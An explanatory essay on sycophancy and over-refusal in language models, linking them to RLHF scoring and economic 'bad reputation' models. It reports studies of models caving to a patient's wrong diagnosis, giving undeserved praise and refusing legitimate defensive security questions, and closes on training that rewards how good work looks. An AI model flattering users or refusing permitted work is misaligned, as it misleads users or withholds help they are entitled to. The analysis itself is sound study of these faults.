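# Sycophancy and over-refusal in language models as learned avoidance of bad-looking outputs

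## What are sycophancy and over-refusal, and who scores a model's answers?

Sycophancy and over-refusal are two common faults of large language models, the AI systems that power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is sycophantic when it agrees with the user's stated or implied view, or praises the user, even though the facts or sound judgment don't support it. A model over-refuses when it turns down a request that its developer's own rules would allow, or gives an answer too empty to help the user.

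Sycophancy and over-refusal may share a cause, even though one gives users what they want to hear and the other withholds what they asked for. Developers train a model using scores that people and programs give its answers, and these scorers often cannot check the fact that decides whether an answer is right. They may mark down a correct answer because it looks like a bad one, and training on such scores will teach the model to avoid answers that look that way. Economists describe a similar problem in models of "bad reputation", where customers punish an honest expert for an action that a bad one might also have taken.

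### Two examples

In 2025 Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, became convinced of a wrong diagnosis through an AI model. He believed that he had Richter's, a rare complication, and that his oncologist's treatment would make him worse, so he refused it. His son consulted two doctors whose study the AI had cited and misdescribed, and both contradicted the AI. Riley eventually relented, but it was too late, and he died of the cancer.

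Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) begin from his case in *The Patient Is Always Right?*. They gave nine models 1,391 clinical cases in a patient's own words and asked for a ranked list of five likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a particular condition for three turns without adding any new symptoms, so the researchers counted any move to that condition as sycophancy. On average, the patient's wrong belief became the model's leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was a near miss, such as a wrong option from the original exam question. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free versions of the two most popular assistants, did better but still adopted a near miss in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations. Some of the first diagnoses must already have been wrong, because even strong models misdiagnose about half the cases in the harder of the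 two collections. The percentages therefore measure how often a model gives way to the patient, whether or not its first diagnosis was right.

Sycophancy differs from ignorance. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that models rejected plainly false statements when the user gave no opinion, but tended to endorse the same statements when the user claimed to agree with them.

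The second example is a network defender who finds an intruder's program on a server and asks a model, "how does this persistence mechanism work?" A persistence mechanism lets malicious software survive a restart. The defender wants to remove it, but an attacker who wanted to copy it would ask the same question. This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer helps with legitimate work but could also help someone cause harm.

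In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a United States college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting deflections and advice too generic to be useful as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts without them. They also refused more often when students said they were authorised defenders (21.8%) than when students did not (11.6%). The researchers suggest that models may have come to associate such statements with attackers, who often make them falsely.

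The models in that study date from 2024, so its rates are out of date, but the problem persists. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system, and its staff needed to give a model real attack commands to reconstruct what had happened. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial providers' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead did the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download.

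### Where the terms come from and what they cover

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, wrote of sycophants who would do whatever makes you happy in the short term. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) lists her description as one source of the term's current use. In 2022 Perez and colleagues measured the behaviour with automatically generated tests and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). In the diagnosis experiment, however, larger models gave in less. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the behaviour in five commercial and open assistants on ordinary writing and question-answering tasks. When a user doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

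Over-refusal got its first systematic test in the same year. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) called the fault "exaggerated safety" and wrote 250 harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones, such as where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of them. Later papers also use the term "false refusal", which Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Over-Refusal* as declining harmless requests that contain terms resembling unsafe ones. That definition includes a cause, surface resemblance. The broader definition, based on the developer's own rules, leaves the cause open, which is better when the cause is in question.

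Researchers agree far less about what "sycophancy" means. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, counted five ways of measuring it and found no study that had measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. The everyday word implies a motive to flatter, so they recommend plainer labels such as "agreeableness bias" when human perception hasn't been measured. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, show that the choice of benchmark can reverse a model's ranking. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models abandon facts under rebuttal, but as the least sycophantic on one that tests for social validation.

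Disagreement is sharpest over warmth and praise. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). On average, the experts rated switching from a right answer to a wrong one after the user objects highest. They also rated unwarranted praise as clearly sycophantic, at 1.74, but deference that shows only in tone or in softened criticism averaged close to neutral. Individual ratings varied widely, so these averages reflect the middle of the experts' opinions more than a consensus.

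A model can also praise a user without agreeing, for example by telling the patient that the diagnosis is wrong but calling the patient's reasoning brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured praise against what the user's contribution and likely ability deserved. It found excessive praise in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's responses and 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Nearly all of the excess was on questions without a clear right answer. GPT-5.4 overpraised in 53.9% of responses on moral reasoning, whereas Claude's rate on economics and chemistry questions was about 1% or lower.

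Sycophancy here means false agreement or undeserved praise. The term describes the output and assumes no motive. Warmth and courtesy don't count unless they displace a correction or an honest assessment. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) draws a similar line, where social accommodation undermines an answer's epistemic integrity. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, likewise warn that polite or cooperative answers may resemble sycophancy but still benefit users. Agreement and praise are separable, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

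### How scores shape a model

A language model starts as a pretrained or "base" model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a document but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Developers usually begin to correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers.

Then come the raters. In the standard procedure, which Sharma and colleagues summarise, crowd-workers read several answers to one prompt and mark the one they prefer. People cannot rate the millions of answers that further training produces, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number. The usual link between the numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$,

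$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If one answer's reward is one point higher, it predicts that raters will choose that answer about 73% of the time, and if the reward is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted choices fit the real ones as closely as possible.

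Suppose raters see the patient's question with two answers, one agreeing with the wrong diagnosis and one correcting it, and 60% of them prefer the one that agrees. The best-fitting rewards then put the agreeing answer ahead by about 0.41. The procedure doesn't take into account which diagnosis was true. The formula also depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the gap is the same whether raters liked the agreement or disliked the correction.

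In the last step the assistant itself trains to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers $y$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model at the start of this step. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training can move the model further from its starting point to increase reward. The whole sequence, from comparisons through reward model to optimisation, is called reinforcement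 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Judges that train and judges that filter

A judge is anyone or anything that scores or filters a model's output, including raters and reward models. A third kind of judge is the automated grader, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of people. Sharma and colleagues noted in 2023 that some developers trained on AI-generated preferences. Automated graders scale well, but they can also miss important things. In the praise study, Vennemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the full conversation and asked it to identify excessive praise. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 against human judgments, while a method that explicitly modelled how much praise the user deserved scored 0.92.

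Raters, reward models and graders can all change the model because their scores are used in its training. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers once the assistant is trained and in use. It flags those it classifies as dangerous, and may block them or pass them to a weaker model, but its verdicts don't change the assistant itself. When it flags the defender's harmless question, it produces a false positive, and the defender gets no answer even though the assistant might have given a good one.

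An assistant may refuse because it was trained to, or a classifier may intervene before the assistant's answer arrives. The two can look the same to the user, and Hugging Face's account of "guardrails" fits either. An explanation of over-refusal needs to distinguish them because only the first involves a model that has learned to avoid something. A classifier contributes to learned avoidance only if developers also use its outputs as training scores.

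### The hypothesis

In both examples, whether the answer was right depends on a hidden state, meaning a fact that the judge cannot see. This is the true diagnosis for the patient and the purpose of the question for the defender. The judge can see the output, which may have a feature that bad outputs often share. Answers that are mistaken or miss the point often flatly contradict the user, and answers that help criminals often explain clearly how an attack works. An output with such a feature is bad-looking, even when it is correct, as it is in both examples.

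The hypothesis is that judges mark down correct answers that resemble bad ones, and that training then teaches models to avoid both the resemblance and those correct answers. A simpler explanation for sycophancy is that people enjoy agreement and reward it. Because a comparison records only which answer won, the two explanations can predict identical training data. Their predictions differ once the judge learns the hidden state. If raters distrust a correction because they cannot check it, showing them the patient's biopsy result should restore its score, whereas raters who simply like agreement would still prefer the answer that agrees.

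Judges cannot fully explain sycophancy. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that RLHF or preference learning is its primary cause, but measurements across the stages of training complicate that opinion. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to release. Every base model already leaned toward a claim in the prompt, before any rater had scored an answer. But the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models and present in every version that had gone through later training.

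The second behaviour is the one a theory of judges might explain. The patient's case is mostly an example of it, since Manoranjan and colleagues found that most changes of diagnosis came only after the patient pushed back. Even for this behaviour, the timing is only suggestive, because later training includes both supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and optimisation against a reward, and a habit that appears then could come from either.

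## How can an honest expert's fear of looking bad destroy the value of advice?

The idea that an expert may avoid a correct action because it looks bad comes from the economics of reputation. Economists mostly see reputation as a good influence. A cook who wants diners to come back has a reason to cook well tonight, and in the standard models people work harder while the market is still judging their ability. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) contrasts these models with a smaller group in which the same concern leads experts to put their effort into looking different from bad experts, which leaves their customers worse off.

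In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model an expert, a car mechanic, whose wish to look good wipes out all the gains from trade.

### The mechanic and the motorists

A mechanic serves many motorists, one after another. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability. Each motorist decides whether to hire him. If she does, he inspects the car, learns which repair it needs and makes one of the two. Later motorists see which repair he made but not which one the car needed.

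The motorist gains $u$ from the right repair, loses $w$ from the wrong one, and gets 0 if she stays away. Ely and Välimäki assume $w > u > 0$. A mechanic who chooses a repair without regard to the fault is right half the time, which gives the motorist $(u-w)/2$ on average. This is negative, so she would rather stay away.

The mechanic may be good or bad. A bad mechanic replaces the engine whatever the fault. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist, so he gains nothing by cheating her. He also cares about his future business, and economists measure how much with a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next period is worth $\delta$ times as much to him as the same payoff now, so a patient mechanic has a $\delta$ close to 1. Each motorist cares only about her own car.

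Take $u = 1$ and $w = 2$, and suppose that motorists initially believe there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. If only one motorist ever came, a good mechanic would serve her honestly. Her expected payoff would be $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-0.5) = 0.985$, so she would hire him. The same would be true of a thousand motorists if none of them could see his earlier repairs, but problems start when they can see them.

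### Eight engines in a row

Suppose that a good mechanic is always honest. He replaces half the engines he sees, while a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. A single tune-up clears him completely, because the bad type never does one. The odds start at 1 to 99, and after $k$ replacements in a row they are $2^k$ to 99. A motorist who puts the probability of a bad type at $\mu$ expects

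$$(1-\mu)\,u + \mu\,\frac{u-w}{2} \;=\; 1 - 1.5\mu$$

and hires him as long as $\mu$ is no more than 2/3.

| Replacements in a row | Probability that the mechanic is bad | Next motorist's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.985 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 0.79 |
| 6 | 39.3% | 0.41 |
| 7 | 56.4% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 72.1% | −0.08 |

After eight replacements in a row, the next motorist stays away. The motorist after her has no new repair to learn from, so she stays away too, and the business never gets another customer.

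This would rarely happen to an honest mechanic, because his first eight cars would all have to need engines, which has a probability of 1 in 256. If any of them needs a tune-up, he proves himself good and the motorists keep coming. He and the motorists would do very well if he could commit to honesty in advance, but he has no way to.

### Why the good mechanic gives a needless tune-up

Imagine that a good mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the eighth car also needs one. If he replaces it, he earns $u$ today and never works again. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses $w$ today but proves that he isn't the bad type. Assume for now that every later motorist then hires him, so that he earns $u$ each time. To compare the two, economists use an average payoff per period, which gives today a weight of $1-\delta$ and the whole future a weight of $\delta$. The needless tune-up is better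 if

$$-(1-\delta)\,w + \delta u \;>\; (1-\delta)\,u .$$

Collecting the terms in $\delta$ gives

$$\delta \;>\; \frac{u+w}{2u+w} \;=\; \frac{3}{4}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, for instance, replacing the engine is worth 0.1 to him and the needless tune-up is worth 0.7.

The eighth motorist can work this out too. A good mechanic will tune her car and a bad one will replace the engine, whatever is wrong with it. Either way, the repair doesn't depend on the fault, so she expects to lose 0.5. She therefore stays away, and would even if she were almost certain that the mechanic was good.

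But then the business ends after seven replacements instead of eight. A mechanic who has replaced six engines faces the same choice with the same payoffs, so he would give the seventh motorist a tune-up whatever her car needed. She foresees this and doesn't hire him. The same reasoning applies to the sixth motorist, the fifth, and so on back to the first. The first motorist is 99% sure that the mechanic is good, and he would serve her honestly if she were his only customer. But because a single engine replacement would now end his business, he would give her a tune-up even if she needed a new engine, so she doesn't hire him either.

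Making bad mechanics rarer doesn't help. If motorists put the chance of a bad mechanic at one in a million, it would take 21 replacements in a row to drive them away instead of eight, and hiring would unravel from there in the same way. Patience normally makes reputation work better, but here it causes the problem. If $\delta$ is below 0.75, the mechanic would rather do the right repair today than do the wrong one to clear his name, so he stays honest and the motorists hire him.

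So far the mechanic has been either fully honest or fully committed to tune-ups, but he could also replace only some of the engines that need it. Wolitzky handles this case by tracking motorists' beliefs instead of counting replacements. He starts by assuming that the highest probability of a bad type at which any motorist would still hire is above zero. Hiring is worthwhile only if a good mechanic gets each kind of fault right reasonably often, so he must do a fair number of tune-ups, and every replacement therefore makes him look noticeably worse. (With these payoffs, the odds of a bad type rise by at least a fifth each time.) When suspicion is just below the highest level, one more replacement would push it past that level and end the business. A patient mechanic would then choose the tune-up whatever the fault, and no motorist would hire him, which contradicts the starting assumption.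 The proof also works for a bad mechanic who chooses to replace engines because he profits from it.

### If motorists may shun a mechanic they know to be good

The argument relied on motorists always hiring a mechanic who has proved himself good. Economists call this kind of assumption renegotiation-proofness. It rules out situations in which both sides know they would gain from dealing with each other but don't.

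Without it, some hiring can survive. If later motorists would mostly stay away even from a proven mechanic, a needless tune-up buys him little, so he has less reason to do one and can be honest with the few people who do hire him. The main theorem shows how little this is worth. Let $\bar V(\mu,\delta)$ be the highest average payoff that a good mechanic can get in any equilibrium, meaning any set of plans that nobody would gain by changing alone. For any positive probability $\mu$ of a bad type,

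$$\lim_{\delta \to 1} \bar V(\mu,\delta) = 0 .$$

In any equilibrium, motorists stop hiring the mechanic after a certain number of engine replacements, and the upper limit on that number doesn't depend on how patient he is. If a tune-up before that point brought him noticeably more work, a patient mechanic would do one whatever the car needed, and motorists would stay away. So a tune-up can't bring him much work, which means that motorists seldom hire even a mechanic they know to be good.

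This result holds in a limit, so we can't conclude much from it about a mechanic of ordinary patience. *When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) gives an explicit ceiling on the payoff for any $\delta$. With the payoffs and the 1% prior used here, that ceiling falls below the value of honest service only when $\delta$ is within about a billionth of 1. The ceiling is loose, and the true payoff may be far lower, but the case for a total collapse at, say, $\delta = 0.9$ depends on assuming that a mechanic who clears his name gets his customers back.

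### An advisor whom nobody can dismiss

In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), advice can become worthless even though the listener, unlike the motorists, can't stay away. The paper begins with a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend the policy against her own judgment, only so that people will listen to her later.

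The model has two periods. In each one the true state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the advisor sees a signal that is right more than half the time but not always. She reports 0 or 1 to a decision maker, who wants his action to match the state as closely as possible. A good advisor wants the same, while a bad advisor always wants a higher action, like a financial advisor trying to offload surplus stock on a client. The true state then becomes public, the decision maker revises his opinion of the advisor, and they play again with a new state.

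In the second period, the advisor no longer needs to protect her reputation. A good advisor reports what she saw, while a bad one always reports 1. The more the decision maker trusts the advisor, the more weight he gives to a report of 1, so both types want him to trust them when that period begins.

In the first period, if reports carry any information at all, a bad advisor must report 1 more often than a good one. A report of 1 therefore always lowers the advisor's reputation, even when it proves correct. Suppose the decision maker starts out 50% sure that the advisor is good, and signals are right 75% of the time. A bad advisor who cares equally about the two periods then always reports 1. If a good advisor tells the truth, a report of 0 raises her reputation to 100% whether or not it is right. A report of 1 lowers it to 20% if it is wrong and to 43% if it is right.

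A good advisor who sees evidence for 1 must therefore choose between a better decision now and more influence later. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that she tells the truth until the second decision matters to her about twelve times as much as the first. Beyond that, she can't be fully honest in equilibrium, and if the second decision matters enough, her first report conveys no information.

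Advice loses all its value because the more often a good advisor falsely reports 0, the stronger her incentive to do so becomes. A report of 1 becomes more damaging to her reputation. The decision maker also gives less weight to a 0, so a false 0 does less harm to the current decision, which the good advisor cares about. A bad advisor, meanwhile, gains little by reporting 1, because the decision maker wouldn't believe her. In the end both types of advisor report in the same way and the decision maker learns nothing, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium.

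Reputation also has benefits in this model. It can restrain a bad advisor, and it helps the decision maker work out whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits can outweigh the lost honesty, but they disappear once the reports become babble, because reports that convey nothing can't reveal which advisors are bad. He also points out that advice is certain to lose all its value only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

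His result depends on several assumptions. The decision maker can't pay the advisor for being right. The advisor's information must be imperfect, because a mistaken report from a perfectly informed advisor would prove that she was bad, and that threat could keep her honest. The direction of bad advisors' bias must also be common knowledge. If they were equally likely to lean either way, neither report would look suspicious, and a good advisor could tell the truth.

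### When reputation turns bad

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine asked how far the mechanic's problem extends to other trades, and they set out the conditions for what they call a bad reputation game. Customers must be able to stay away, and when they do, later customers must learn nothing about how the expert would have behaved. An action is "friendly" if customers will take part only when they think the expert is reasonably likely to choose it. A bad signal is an observation that the bad type's action produces more often than any other action does, but that friendly actions sometimes produce too. A temptation is an action that makes every bad signal less likely and every other signal more likely, whether or not it benefits the expert today. Finally, staying away must be the worst thing customers can do to the expert.

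They apply these conditions to a teacher whose students fill in course evaluations. A well-taught class gives a good evaluation 90% of the time and a badly taught one 10% of the time, but rigged evaluations are always good. Per student, the teacher gains 2 from a good evaluation, loses 1 by teaching well and loses 3 by rigging. If she teaches only once, her best choice is to teach well without rigging, which earns her 0.8 per student on average.

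| Condition | Mechanic | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can stay away | Motorists need not hire | Students need not enrol |
| Friendly action | Match the repair to the fault | Teach well and don't rig |
| Bad signal | An engine replacement | A poor evaluation |
| Bad type's action | Always replace the engine | Teach badly and don't rig |
| Temptation | Always do a tune-up | Teach badly and rig |
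| Worst outcome | No customers | An empty class |

A good teacher will get a poor evaluation one time in ten through bad luck. If students suspect she might be a bad teacher, a run of poor evaluations could leave her with no students, so she is tempted to rig them. Once she does, teaching well no longer affects her evaluations, and she stops making the effort. Students foresee this and don't enrol. If she cares enough about the future, what she gains over a long career falls to roughly what she would get from an empty classroom.

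The condition about the worst outcome is needed because a harsher threat can keep an expert honest. Ely and colleagues construct a game in which customers can leave in two ways, one of which hurts the expert more. The tempting action often produces a telltale signal, and customers respond to it by leaving in the way that hurts the expert more. The expert then prefers to act honestly and risk looking bad, and customers keep hiring.

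### What brings the customers back

One remedy is to have enough mechanics who are honest on principle and would never do a needless repair, even to help their reputation. Wolitzky shows that if their share is at least $(w-u)/(w+u)$, or one third with $u = 1$ and $w = 2$, motorists will hire regardless of what the other mechanics do. A good mechanic who cares about his reputation can then give one needless tune-up to prove himself and serve everyone honestly afterwards.

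A few mechanics who are honest on principle make little difference, because a good mechanic still gains just as much by separating himself from the bad ones when one more engine replacement would end his business. If 1% of mechanics are bad, the theorem of Ely and colleagues guarantees the collapse as long as fewer than about 0.6% are honest on principle. The theorem doesn't settle what happens between 0.6% and a third. When bad mechanics and those honest on principle are both very rare, the honest ones must be many times more common than the bad ones to escape the result.

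The effect also disappears if customers can observe the expert's action perfectly. The mechanic's action is his whole rule for matching repairs to faults, including what he would have done if the car had had the other fault. Motorists who could see that rule would recognise an honest mechanic on his first job, so he would have no reason to distort his choice of repair.

The mechanic can achieve the same effect by giving the motorist money along with the repair. If the gift covers her expected loss of 0.5 from a repair that ignores the fault, she will hire him whatever he does to the car. A good mechanic can then pay once to show that he isn't the bad type, and be honest from then on. A gift too small to persuade her by itself changes nothing. The remedy also works only if the bad type doesn't copy it, and in this version he never gives money.

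Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can also be avoided when all the parties, including the customers, have long-run objectives. A motorist who will never return has no reason to risk 0.5 to find out whether the mechanic is good, because only later motorists would benefit from what she learned. Someone who expected to need him for years might accept a bad repair now to learn this.

Telling motorists how earlier repairs turned out doesn't remove the effect if the news is at all unreliable. Suppose that later motorists learn whether each repaired car runs, and that even a good mechanic misdiagnoses 5% of cars. If he replaces an engine and the car runs, the odds that he is bad rise by only about 5%. If the car still doesn't run, they rise twentyfold, because a good mechanic seldom has such a failure while a bad one has it with half his cars. Two failures would raise the motorists' suspicion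 from 1% to 80%. A good mechanic will have some failures through honest error, and a tune-up still shows that he isn't bad, so he is still tempted to do one when the car needs a new engine. Ely and colleagues prove that his payoff still falls towards zero as he becomes more patient, however accurate the news is, unless it is perfect.

More accurate news may still help a mechanic whose patience is fixed. Misdiagnoses limit his payoff, and as they become rarer, that limit rises until it no longer rules out honest service. The theorem shows that no level of accuracy short of perfection is enough for mechanics of every level of patience, but it doesn't show that very accurate news is useless in practice.

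Forgetting the past does little to help either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines motorists who can see only recent periods. If they can see far back, bad signals keep some of them from hiring, and the resulting gap in the record discourages later motorists too. If they can see only a short way back, the mechanic has no reason to distort his repairs, but the motorists never learn enough to change their decisions. No length of memory in between gives them useful information without also giving the mechanic a reason to distort his repairs.

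### Do people behave this way?

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, tested the theory in a laboratory. One long-term player faced a series of short-term partners. The researchers varied whether the partners could see the long-term player's past choices, and they designed the games so that reputation could either help or hurt that player.

In Grosskopf and Sarin's experiment, reputation seldom did any harm. The theory predicts that a sufficiently patient expert loses practically everything, but the experiment gives little evidence of such a general collapse. Reputation also helped less than the theory predicts in cases where it should have helped. When protecting a reputation conflicted with concern for other people, concern for others had a much stronger influence.

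That concern would weaken the mechanic's temptation. Suppose giving a customer the wrong repair troubles him so much that it lowers his payoff by 8 instead of 2. The patience he needs for a needless tune-up to be worthwhile then rises from 0.75 to 0.9. People who would never do it, whatever they stood to gain, correspond to mechanics who are honest on principle, and if customers expect to meet enough of them, they will keep hiring. The experiment is therefore compatible with the model's logic, but it counts against assuming that experts care about their current customer only as much as the customer does.

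## Do the people and programs that score answers fit the role of the wary customer?

Raters, reward models and automated graders fit the role in part. They usually can't check the hidden state, and they can mark an answer down for how it looks, much as the motorists held engine replacements against the mechanic. But they can't take their business elsewhere, and most of them keep no record of the model they are scoring. A developer's customers and regulators can do both. The theory might therefore apply both in training, where a model faces its judges, and in the market, where a developer faces the public, business clients and regulators.

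| Part | In training | In the market |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Fits if the model knows more than its judge | Fits: the developer, which decides how cautious its model is |
| Customer | Fits partly: judges score answers but don't bear the cost of a bad one | Fits: the public, business clients and regulators |
| Hidden state | Fits for the truth of a claim, less well for a user's purpose | Fits: whether the developer weighed the risks well |
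| Suspicious action | Fits: contradicting the user, or explaining how an attack works | Fits: giving an answer that people later link to harm |
| Bad type | Fits partly: a model that guesses, or one that explains attacks to anybody | Fits: a careless developer |
| Exit | Doesn't fit: the judge has to give a score | Fits: cancelling a contract or restricting a product |

### What the model knows and the judge doesn't

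The mechanic knows what is wrong with the car, and the motorist doesn't. A model can have the same advantage with the patient's diagnosis, because it may know more medicine than the rater, who has no biopsy result to go by. The network defender's question is different because the model can't tell the purpose of the question either. In that case the model is like a mechanic who can't see the fault and so has no honest repair to give up.

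For dual-use requests, then, the theory applies only where the model can tell legitimate requests from harmful ones better than its judge can. That might happen if the model sees a long conversation and the judge sees only the last message. Where neither can tell, refusing may be the right response to the risk, and any over-refusal in that case must come from overestimating the danger or undervaluing the help.

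### Why a correction can look like a mistake

Contradicting a user is suspicious only if bad models do it more often than good ones. Wolitzky traces this kind of problem to a 1990 model by the economists Scharfstein and Stein, in which a financial advisor wants the market to think she is smart. If everyone expects asset A to be the better buy, recommending B makes her look less smart, so she can't always report her findings honestly.

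The same reasoning applies to corrections. Suppose that users are right 80% of the time. A knowledgeable model contradicts them only when they are wrong, while a poor model answers at random and contradicts them half the time. A rater who initially considers the two models equally likely should put the chance of a poor model at 71% after a contradiction and 38% after agreement. A knowledgeable model that corrects a mistaken user therefore looks worse than one that agrees with the mistake. The poor model is a less extreme case than the mechanic who replaces every engine, since it has no bad motive and often agrees with people.

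The theory predicts sycophancy only if raters worry more about models that are wrong than about models that flatter. If raters expected flattery, the bad type would be a model that always agrees, and a correction would show that a model was not that type, just as a tune-up did for the mechanic. If users were right only half the time, raters would learn nothing about a model from seeing it contradict a user. The prediction is clearer for dual-use requests. A model without safeguards would explain attacks to anybody, so giving such an explanation would count against a model.

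### What training lacks

A paid rater who distrusts both answers in a comparison still has to pick one, so training has no equivalent of the mechanic losing all his customers. The damage appears in the answers instead. Morris's advisor is a closer match than the mechanic, because her listener can't dismiss her either. A safety classifier is most like a motorist who refuses to hire. When it blocks an answer, nobody finds out whether the answer would have helped, just as nobody learns from a repair that never happens.

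Most raters also see each answer without the model's history, so they can't grow warier of a particular model after several suspicious answers. They do remember how different kinds of answers have turned out. If blunt contradictions have often been wrong, a rater may distrust the next one, whichever model wrote it, and a single model can't remove that distrust by giving good answers. A reward model is trained on raters' past verdicts and usually stays the same while the assistant trains against it.

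A more basic difference is that the distortion can arise in training without patience or strategy. The mechanic gives a needless tune-up, at some loss to himself, only if future customers matter enough to him. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and would do so even if each answer were the last. Unless the score rewards correctness, only the penalty for moving far from the starting model counteracts this. Some models do reason about their grader, but the distortion can arise in models that don't. It should therefore arise more easily in training than among mechanics.

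Finally, a judge may be displeased rather than suspicious. A user may well resent a correction that is plainly true, whereas a motorist doesn't resent a new engine that her car needs. Reputation models don't include this reaction, which could produce sycophancy by itself. It explains over-refusal less well, since raters have no obvious reason to dislike a clear explanation of how a piece of malware survives a restart.

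### An illustration with made-up numbers

Suppose that 80% of a model's suspicious-looking answers are correct and worth +1 each, while the other 20% are harmful and worth −5 each. The judge can't tell them apart, so every one of them gets the average:

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2$$

Withholding an answer scores 0, so training favours withholding every answer, although four in five are correct. If the judge could check, the model would learn to give the correct answers and withhold the harmful ones, which would score an average of 0.8 per request. That assumes the model can tell which are which. If it can't, withholding everything is the best policy at these stakes.

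The average score turns positive when more than five in six answers are correct. At 84% it is +0.04, and training favours giving every answer, including the harmful ones. A judge who can't see the hidden state can therefore make a model too permissive as easily as too cautious, depending on a small change in the share of correct answers.

Optimisation can turn a reward difference of 0.2 into a large change in behaviour. The RLHF objective given earlier weights the penalty for moving away from the starting model by $1/\beta$, so full optimisation multiplies the odds of answering by $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the reward for answering minus the reward for withholding. With $d = -0.2$ and a penalty weight of 0.1, $\beta = 10$ and the odds are multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. A model that initially answered half of these requests would then answer about 12% of them.

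Now let half of the correct answers vanish while the harmful ones remain. Of every 100 suspicious answers, 40 correct and 20 harmful ones are left. A judge who re-estimates from these arrives at

$$\frac{40 \times 1 + 20 \times (-5)}{60} = -1.$$

If models also withhold half of the remaining correct answers, the average falls to −2. Each withheld answer makes the ones that are left look worse, which increases the next model's incentive to withhold.

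This spiral requires a judge that revises its scores as the mix of answers changes. A fixed reward model would keep giving −0.2, which is enough to cause the distortion but not the spiral. The spiral also requires correct answers to disappear faster than harmful ones. Training a single model only on how answers look wouldn't cause that, because it suppresses both kinds equally. It could happen across a market if careful developers taught their models to refuse and careless ones didn't.

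Updating can also make scores more accurate. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that a judge who reasons perfectly and knows exactly how a model behaves scores it correctly on average without checking any answer. If she knew that the model withheld every harmful answer, she would score its suspicious-looking answers at +1. The researchers call this case unrealistic, and a rater comparing two answers has no such knowledge of the model that wrote them.

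### Judges who see only part of what happened

The main argument of Lang and colleagues is about judges who lack that knowledge. In their model, an AI agent sees everything that happens during a task, but the human judge sees only part of it. The judge forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever piece of work seems better under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the judge had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it teaches the agent to maximise how good its work looks.

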